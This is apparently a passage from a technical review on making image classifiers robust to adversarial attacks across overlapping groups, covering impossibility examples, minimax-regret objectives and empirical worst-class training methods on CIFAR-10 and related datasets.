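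Ahmadi and colleagues don't discuss this attack. They avoid using group membership because of the objection to basing decisions on protected attributes, and because it is hard to identify a group such as stop signs without first solving the classification problem.

Neither reason applies to every family. In the self-driving-car example, the groups are stretches of adjacent frames, and the car's clock shows when the camera recorded each frame, which a sticker on a road sign can't change. A hospital likewise knows which clinic a scan came from without examining the scan. Altering the image doesn't change such records, though they can be wrong or forged.

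### Two groups that no classifier can serve

Without trusted membership, the stronger promise can be impossible to keep. The following argument is worked out here, not taken from a published source.

In the example of the two towns, group A has signs for 30 and group B has signs for 50. Suppose the attacker can turn every photograph in either group into the same image z. H contains one classifier that always answers "30" and another that always answers "50". The first has a robust error of 0% on A and the second has 0% on B, so the lowest robust error H can achieve on each group, taken separately, is zero.

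As in the earlier example with a shared altered version, a deterministic classifier must give z one label, so its robust error is 100% on at least one group.

A mixture does better, but not by enough. If it answers "30" on z with probability q, its expected robust error is at least 1 − q on A and at least q on B, so the error is at least 50% on one of them.

The groups don't overlap, so for ordinary error we could use a different classifier for each. That doesn't help here, because z looks the same whichever group it came from. More data, unlimited computing time or classifiers outside H wouldn't help either. The benchmark here is each group's own optimum, which is zero, whereas in the earlier example it was OPT_max, which was 100%.

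If only some photographs can become z, the damage is proportionate. Let s_A and s_B be the shares of the two groups that can. Every deterministic classifier then has a robust error of at least the smaller share on one of the groups. For a mixture, the highest group error is at least

s_A · s_B/(s_A + s_B)

With both shares at 10%, these limits are 10% and 5%, while each group's optimum may still be zero.

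The closest published case is an impossibility result by Rothblum and Yona. Their loss combines mistakes with a penalty for giving different predictions to people whom some measure treats as similar. In their example, everyone in group T has the label 1, and group S consists of T plus other people with the label 0. The measure treats these two kinds of people as interchangeable. T does best if its members get a 1, but S does best if everyone gets a 0, so no classifier can give both groups their best result. Robust loss also links inputs with different labels when an attacker can change both into the same input.

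Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether stronger bounds on each group's robust error are possible. The two-town example rules out one natural improvement, replacing OPT_max with each group's own optimum in every case. Allowing a constant factor β doesn't help, because β times zero is still zero and the allowance βε can be as small as we like. But the example doesn't rule out better guarantees relative to OPT_max, such as a factor below 2 for a deterministic classifier. OPT_max is 100% in this example, so every classifier is multi-robust and the weaker promise gives no protection. This is an extreme form of the problem with the speed-limit signs.

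### When the promise returns

The stronger promise is possible again if the predictor receives the original image's groups from a trusted source along with the altered input. The list then uses those groups to pick an entry, so the attacker can't change which classifier is used, and the image's robust loss is that classifier's robust loss. Adding an entry again affects only images in its own group, so the proof that Prepend stops still works.

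Prepend would normally need an oracle that minimises robust loss, but the results above suggest a way around this. Running the algorithm of Feige and colleagues separately on each group's examples gives one majority vote per group, with a robust error of at most twice the group's optimum plus a small allowance. Prepend can then choose among these votes instead of the members of H. When it stops, the list's robust error on every group in the training data is at most twice that group's optimum, plus an allowance from each algorithm. With mixtures instead of votes, the factor of 2 disappears, provided that the attacker must choose a version of the example before a classifier is drawn from the mixture.

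Each group can also be promised its own best result if every altered version in U(x) belongs to exactly the same groups as x, because the predictor can then identify the groups correctly from the altered input. Suppose the groups are night scenes, with an average brightness below 30% of the maximum, and day scenes, with an average above 35%. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a 32 by 32 image covers 2.4% of the pixels, so it can shift the average by at most 2.4 percentage points. A cut-off at 32.5% therefore sorts every attacked image correctly. With double masking, the system would have to measure the brightness before adding any masks and use that measurement throughout, because the masks darken the image much more than the patch can.

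A good predictor is also guaranteed to exist under a weaker condition, which is that no altered version can come from two originals with different labels. We can then give each version the label of its originals, which makes the robust error zero on every group. This condition removes the conflict in the two-town example, but it doesn't give a learner a way to find such a predictor.

### Minimising the largest excess

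A less ambitious aim keeps the per-group optima as the standard but accepts that no single classifier may reach all of them. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, minimise the highest regret (a group's error minus its own optimum), as Mo and colleagues do. In the notation for group robust error, the objective is

min over h in H of max over j of [ R_j(h) − min over h′ in H of R_j(h′) ]

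As with OPT_max, a single classifier in H can always achieve this minimum or come arbitrarily close to it, but the minimum may be a poor result. In the example with two towns, it is 100 percentage points.

Agarwal and Zhang study ordinary loss when the test population may be any of several reweightings of the training data, which includes groups as one case. They use a small estimation problem to show how noise misleads a learner that looks only at the highest error. One quantity is always 0.1, and another is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate for both. The average squared errors for the two quantities are 0.04 and 0.29 with the estimate 0.3, and 0.25 and 0.26 with 0.6. Minimising the highest error therefore selects 0.6, although 0.3 is much better for the first quantity and only slightly worse for the second. Most of the second quantity's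 error is noise that no estimate can remove. Regret is the error above that of the better estimate for each quantity. The highest regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so minimax regret selects 0.3.

Their algorithm uses an ordinary ERM oracle and raises the weight of each distribution according to its regret. In Algorithm 2, the corresponding change would be to multiply each group weight P_j by

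1 + δ′(R_j(h_t) − o_j)

where o_j is the group's optimum. The inner loop stays the same, because subtracting a fixed number from each group's error doesn't change which classifier has the lowest weighted error.

In the earlier example, classifier u has errors of 2% on A and 12% on B, and v has errors of 9% and 6%. Classifier v is better on highest error, at 9% against 12%, but u is better on highest regret, at 6 points against 7. In a long run, the modified algorithm would return u in about seven of every 13 rounds, compared with three for the original. The average errors would approach 5.2% on A and 9.2% on B, each about 3.2 points above the group's optimum, instead of 7.4% on both.

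The change also helps with groups on which every classifier does badly. In the earlier example with 50 groups, the speed-limit signs had an unavoidable error of 40% and gained almost all the weight. If the lowest possible error on each of the other groups is 1%, a classifier with 40% error on the signs and 1% elsewhere has zero regret on every group, so the weights now stay equal. A classifier with 40% error on every group has an average regret of about 38 percentage points, which the inner algorithm's guarantee rules out.

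An ordinary oracle doesn't directly give o_j under attack. But one extra run of the inner algorithm on each group gives a mixture whose robust error is at most slightly above o_j and may be below it. We can use that error as the group's benchmark. For 50 groups, this adds 50 inner runs to the roughly 3,500 others.

As noted earlier, minimax regret can favour a classifier that is worse for the group already doing worst. An example from Agarwal and Zhang with three classifiers shows how large the cost can be. In a version with round numbers, their errors are:

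| | Group A | Group B | Highest error | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60 points |
| Second | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50 points |
| Third | 51% | 40% | 51% | 51 points |

The third classifier is better when judged by highest error, but the second is better when judged by highest regret. Compared with the third, the second is one percentage point better on A and 50 points worse on B.

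## What has been measured and tried in neural networks

Ahmadi and colleagues report no experiments and do not recommend boosting for neural networks. The closest evidence comes from experiments on classes, which are groups defined by a label such as "cat" or "truck". Classes do not overlap, because each image has one correct label.

Results for classes may not hold for other groups. A classifier that always predicts "cat" makes no robust errors on cats, so a learner can reduce robust errors on its weakest class by predicting that label more often, though it then makes more errors on the other classes. Predicting one label more often doesn't work for a group such as night scenes, which contains images with many different labels.

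### How uneven robustness is

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 test images per class. The attacker can usually change every colour value in an image by up to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still labels correctly under a particular attack, which a stronger attack might lower.

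Ordinary training gives no resistance to such changes. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a network trained this way that labelled 94.6% of clean images correctly, and at least 86.3% in every class. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, its accuracy was 0%. Adversarial training raised average accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.4%, but accuracy in the weakest class was only 16.8%.

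In 2020, Philipp Benz and others described gaps in robust accuracy between classes, and groups led by Han Xu and Qi Tian confirmed them in 2021. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) reports that Benz's group found gaps that could exceed 30 percentage points. Xu's group proposed an early remedy, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which gives weak classes more weight during training and exposes them to larger input changes than the other classes.

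The weakest class tends to do even worse when there are more classes. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, adversarially trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and measured a robust accuracy of 28% on average and 0% on the weakest class. They also attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with image changes of various sizes and again found large differences between classes. Adversarial training is therefore not the only cause of the unevenness, and some of it probably comes from the images themselves.

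### A score for each class

Shah and colleagues wanted to compare classes without running any attacks. Their method, GF-Score, starts from the network's confidence in each label. For an image x, let p_y be the confidence in the correct label and p_w the highest confidence in any wrong label. The image's score is

g(x) = √(π/2) · max(p_y − p_w, 0)

If the network is 70% confident in "cat" and 20% confident in "dog", a photograph of a cat scores 1.25 times the gap of 0.5, or about 0.63. An image that the network mislabels scores zero. The score of a class is the average over its images, and the network's overall score is the weighted average of the class scores.

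They applied this to 22 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks. Seventeen classify CIFAR-10 images and five classify ImageNet images. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and "dog" in the other four. "Automobile" was the strongest in ten. Because the networks were trained in many different ways, Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to the data, in which cats and dogs look alike and vehicles are distinctive.

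They also found that networks with a higher overall score tend to have a larger gap between their strongest and weakest classes, which they describe as a tension between robustness and fairness. But the gap is a poor measure of how well the weakest class does. One CIFAR-10 network has a gap of only 0.11, with class scores from 0.047 to 0.158. The network with the highest overall score has a gap of 0.32, but its weakest class scores 0.335, more than twice the score of the first network's strongest class.

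Multi-robustness looks only at the worst group, and by that standard the second network is clearly better. The gap between classes doesn't show how well the worst class does, since a network that fails on every image has no gap. In these results, as the overall score rises, the weakest class's score generally rises too, and the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, tends to fall.

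On ImageNet, the lowest score among the 1,000 classes is close to zero in all five networks. It is at most 0.009, and in two networks it rounds to 0.000.

GF-Score does not measure robust error. Suppose every image in one class scores 0.5, while in another class half the images score 1 and half score 0, so both classes have a score of 0.5. If the scores were exact distances to the nearest successful attack, an attacker limited to changes of size 0.4 would fail on every image in the first class and succeed on half the images in the second.

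Shah and colleagues describe g(x) as a certified lower bound on the change needed to alter the network's label. I doubt that this holds for individual images. Before computing the confidences, they divide the network's raw outputs by a constant called the temperature, which never affects which label comes first. With the softmax formula, which they use for ImageNet, a low enough temperature brings the score of every correctly labelled image close to the maximum of 1.25, even if a tiny change to the image would make the network mislabel it. Confidence can bound the distance to a mistake only if there is a limit on how quickly it changes with the image.

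The score does contain some information about robustness. Shah and colleagues choose the temperature at which the score's ranking of the networks best matches their ranking by accuracy on clean images. The resulting order of the CIFAR-10 networks has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the leaderboard's order under attack, where 1 is perfect agreement. This comparison uses overall scores, not scores for individual classes. With 1,000 images per class, their statistical margin for each class score is 0.069, more than half of the first network's gap.

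### Training for the worst class

Class focused online learning (CFOL), the method of Pethick and colleagues, is a practical counterpart of the group reweighting in Algorithm 2. Instead of training a new classifier for each set of weights, it updates the weights while a single network is training. With K classes, each step works as follows:

1. Draw a class y with probability p_y, then draw one of its images at random.
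2. Attack the image and train the network on the altered version, as in ordinary adversarial training.
3. If the network mislabels the altered version, add η/p_y to the class's score w_y, where η is a small positive number.
4. Compute q_y = exp(w_y)/Σ exp(w_j) for every class, and set the new probabilities to p_y = γ/K + (1 − γ)q_y.

(The published pseudocode subtracts in step 3, which would move the weight away from difficult classes.)

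Dividing by p_y corrects for how often the algorithm draws each class. Suppose it draws cats 20% of the time and cars 5% of the time, and the network fails on 70% of cats and 30% of cars. In 1,000 steps with these probabilities, it draws about 200 cats, and the network fails on about 140 of them. Each of these failures adds 5η. It draws about 50 cars, and the network fails on about 15, each of which adds 20η. The totals are about 700η for cats and 300η for cars, in proportion to their error rates.

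The constant γ sets a minimum probability of drawing each class. With γ = 1/2 and ten classes, half of all draws are uniform, so each class has at least a 5% chance of being drawn.

The table shows robust accuracy with ordinary adversarial training and with CFOL. PGD (projected gradient descent) is an attack that alters the image in small steps to increase the network's loss. It is usually weaker than AutoAttack. STL10 and Imagenette are other collections of photographs.

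| Images and attack | Average, ordinary | Average, CFOL | Worst class, ordinary | Worst class, CFOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 51.4% | 50.1% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 46.4% | 44.4% | 12.6% | 20.7% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 28.2% | 25.2% | 0% | 4% |
| STL10, PGD | 36.9% | 37.6% | 5.9% | 12.3% |
| Imagenette, AutoAttack | 59.1% | 58.4% | 22.5% | 31.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the weakest class gains about eight percentage points and the average falls by one or two. On CIFAR-100, where each class has only 100 test images, the gain is four images.

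The class weights have to change during training. Pethick and colleagues also tried fixing them in advance, based on a trained network's robust accuracy on each class, and then retraining from scratch. Accuracy on the worst class under PGD was between 21.8% and 23.3%, no better than without class weights. This fits the theory, in which the weights protect a group because they are updated according to each new classifier's mistakes.

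Raising γ increases average accuracy but reduces the gain for the worst class. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 51.1% and worst-class accuracy 27.2% with γ = 0.9, compared with 50.1% and 30.8% with γ = 0.5. The worst-class accuracy for γ = 0.5 had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across the runs, so a difference of one or two points between methods is little evidence that one is better.

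The theorem for CFOL is too weak to explain these results. It assumes that the network makes at most C robust errors in T training steps, whatever classes the algorithm draws. Under this assumption, networks saved at random points in training have an average robust error on the worst class of the training data of at most 6C/T, plus terms that shrink as training gets longer and more networks are saved.

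This bound is below 100% only if the network errs in fewer than one step in six. The assumption also has to hold when every draw comes from the hardest class. If the error rate on that class were two thirds, roughly what CFOL achieves on CIFAR-10 test images, the bound would be 400%. The theorem doesn't compare the result with OPT_max. It bounds the average error of several saved networks, although Pethick and colleagues found that a single network was enough in practice.

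### Updating the weights once per epoch

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, update the class weights less often. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), their method measures the network's loss under attack on separate validation images. It keeps one weight for each class and one for the overall average, and makes each weight proportional to

exp(η · total validation loss so far)

With η = 0.1, if one class's loss is 0.5 higher than another's in every epoch, its weight is 2.7 times the other's weight after 20 epochs and 20 times after 60. The network then trains on the weighted sum of the losses.

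WAT builds on TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, WAT raised worst-class accuracy from 21.7% to 30.1% and lowered average accuracy from 48.6% to 46.0%. With a larger network, worst-class accuracy rose from 20.9% to 30.7% and average accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.1%.

The same study also tested the two earlier remedies on the smaller network. The better version of FRL reached 26.1% on the worst class, with an average of 45.9%. The method from Benz's group reached 29.2% on the worst class, almost as high as WAT, but its average was only 40.3%. It made the classes more equal than WAT did, partly by doing worse on the stronger ones, which is the levelling down that critics of equal error rates object to.

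The constant η sets how strongly WAT favours the weakest class. Increasing η from 0.05 to 0.5 raised the worst class from 28.1% to 31.1% but lowered the average from 47.1% to 44.0%. This was a much worse trade-off than for the first few points of improvement over TRADES.

Li and Liu score each method by its relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus its relative loss in average accuracy. For WAT with the smaller network, the gain is 39% and the loss is 5%, which gives a score of about 0.33. The score is misleading when worst-class accuracy starts near zero. On CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, TRADES had 1% accuracy on the weakest class and 23.6% on average. A network with 2% accuracy on every class would double the worst-class accuracy and lose 92% of the average accuracy, so it would count as an improvement.

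Their main theorem about training also has a gap, because it bounds the highest class loss after choosing the best epoch separately for each class. Suppose the network's loss is 0.2 on cats and 0.6 on dogs after one epoch, then 0.6 on cats and 0.2 on dogs after the next. Choosing the best epoch for each class gives 0.2 for both, but the network from either epoch has a worst-class loss of 0.6. Using each network only on its better class would require already knowing which images show cats. Algorithm 2's guarantee avoids this problem because it averages each group's error before taking the maximum.

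### Methods from 2025

Zhao and colleagues adjust the labels that the network learns from. They use distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger robust network (the teacher) assigns to the labels. Their method, Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD), gives each class its own temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the teacher's probabilities concentrate on the most likely label.

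Suppose the teacher assigns 70% to "cat", 20% to "dog" and 10% to "deer". A temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 91%, 7% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 52%, 28% and 20%. After each epoch, ABSLD lowers the temperature for classes on which the student's loss is above average and raises it for the others. If cats are a weak class, the student gets a stronger signal to answer "cat" on photographs of cats.

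The table gives some results that Zhao and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, all with the same type of small network. RSLAD, the distillation method on which they built ABSLD, treats all classes alike. DAFA, from 2024, adjusts the weights and the size of the training attacks based on which classes resemble each other.

| Training method | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.4% | 16.8% |
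| TRADES | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| FRL | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| WAT | 46.0% | 29.5% |
| DAFA | 48.1% | 29.0% |
| RSLAD | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| ABSLD | 50.3% | 31.0% |
| ABSLD with class weights and attack sizes | 49.2% | 35.0% |

The method in the last row adds two older ideas to ABSLD. It gives weak classes more weight in the loss and allows training attacks on them to be up to twice as large as usual. Compared with RSLAD, it gains 9.5 points on the worst class but loses about two points in average accuracy. RSLAD is the right comparison for judging this drop because much of ABSLD's advantage over WAT in average accuracy comes from having a robust teacher.

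ABSLD also helps on harder datasets, though accuracy on the worst classes starts very low. For CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues report accuracy on the worst tenth of the classes, since a single class has too few test images. Under AutoAttack, switching from RSLAD to ABSLD raised this accuracy from 3.7% to 5.6% and lowered the average from 26.5% to 25.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy on the worst tenth rose from 0.9% to 2.3% and the average fell from 18.8% to 17.7%.

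Distillation can itself make robustness less equal across classes. In *FERD*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied distillation when the teacher's training data is no longer available and the student has to learn from synthetic images. They found that students inherit the teacher's pattern of strong and weak classes, with larger gaps between them, even when the synthetic data has equally many images of each class. They also found that attacks succeed more often when they push an image towards certain labels.

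FERD therefore generates more images of weak classes. It attacks the synthetic images and measures the margin by which the teacher's output for the correct label exceeds its highest output for any wrong label. Classes with a small or negative margin get a larger share of the new images. FERD also spreads the training attacks over all the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, these changes raised the worst class's robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.4 points over the best earlier method of this kind. Under FGSM, the fast but weaker attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the gain was 15.1 points, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the improvement.

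### Age, gender and image conditions

In *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) measured the effect of attacks on overlapping groups. They attacked networks that compress a photograph of a face into a short code and reconstruct the photograph from that code. From CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, they drew 60 training images for each of four subgroups: young women, young men, old women and old men. They compared these subgroups, and also women with men and old people with young people.

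These networks reconstruct images instead of predicting labels, so the study measured how far an attack moved the reconstruction from the one for the original photograph. Attacks moved it further for old people than for young people, and further for women than for men. A shortage of examples might explain the result for old people, since CelebA contains fewer of them than young people, but it can't explain the result for women, who outnumber men in the dataset. Old women were the least protected subgroup and also the smallest.

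Without an attack, the network reconstructed some photographs of old people with less than half the usual loss for certain young people, but attacks did more damage to those photographs of old people. An audit that measures only performance without attacks could therefore rank the subgroups by robustness in the wrong order.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues then changed a training constant that controls how strongly the network organises its codes. A moderate value made every subgroup more robust and reduced the differences between them, but it also made many reconstructions look like people from the larger subgroups. For example, the reconstruction of an old woman's photograph could look like a younger person or a man. This is harmful in itself, and measuring how far the attack moves the reconstruction doesn't capture it.

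Accuracy can differ widely between overlapping groups even without an attacker. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited networks that predict gender from photographs of faces. They formed subgroups by combining personal attributes, such as race and age, with conditions such as lighting and image quality. On the UTKFace dataset, one network was right on 92.3% of all photographs but only 65.9% of those in the worst subgroup. Accuracy under the worst single condition, strong lighting, was 86.6%, so checking one condition at a time would have missed most of this gap.

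Group DRO, a standard method that gives more weight to high-loss groups during training, raised the worst subgroup's accuracy on UTKFace to 72.7%, while overall accuracy fell to 89.4%. But with the same type of network on CelebA, it lowered worst-subgroup accuracy from 91.4% to 89.6%. Fixed weights based on subgroup size did better in both cases.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The UTKFace figures of 65.91% and 72.73% match 29 and 32 correct answers out of 44. If the worst subgroup had only 44 photographs and was the same with and without Group DRO, then Group DRO got three more of them right.

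Improving a group's ordinary accuracy may also make it less robust. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviews evidence that methods that give under-represented groups more influence can make them easier to attack. One reason is that these methods can reduce the average distance between training examples and the boundary where the network's label changes, so an attacker needs a smaller change to cross it. Training with group weights but no attacks is therefore not a safe substitute for multi-robust training.

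### Parts of the objective without a test

None of these experiments trains a classifier to withstand attacks on every group in an overlapping family. The worst-class methods use attacks, but only on disjoint classes. The face study measures overlapping groups under attack but does not train for the worst group. The gender experiments with Group DRO assign each photograph to a single subgroup and involve no attacker.

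CFOL should be easy to extend to overlapping groups. It could draw a group instead of a class and then draw one of the group's members at random. The probability of drawing an image in several groups would then equal its example weight in Algorithm 2. The attack and the training step would stay the same, and the network would still not need an image's groups to make predictions. It is unknown whether the gains would be as large, since the network could no longer raise accuracy on a weak group just by predicting its label more often.

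The benchmark is also untested. Zhao and colleagues' best network has a robust accuracy of 35% on its worst class, so its highest class error is at least 65%. Nobody knows OPT_max for networks of this type. If it is 60%, the network may be close to optimal. If it is 30%, the network fails even the looser standard of 2-multi-robustness, whose limit would be 60% plus a small allowance.

Part of the difficulty is that some attacks allow too many altered images for the inner loop of Algorithm 2 to keep a weight for each. If every colour value in a 32 by 32 pixel image can change by up to 8 whole levels in either direction, there are up to 17^3072 altered versions. The training methods above therefore rely on attack programs instead.

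Patch attacks with double masking would allow a more direct test, because each photograph has only 666 masked images, few enough to check them all. Saxena and colleagues have already made one such measurement on traffic signs, where the ordinarily trained classifier's group robust error on the masks was exactly 100% for speed-limit signs. A test of multi-robustness could add overlapping groups, such as signs photographed at night or from a distance, and compare training for the average with training for the worst group. It could also keep several networks from the same run and check whether the error of their majority vote on any group comes close to twice the average error of a network drawn at random from them, which is the most the theory allows.
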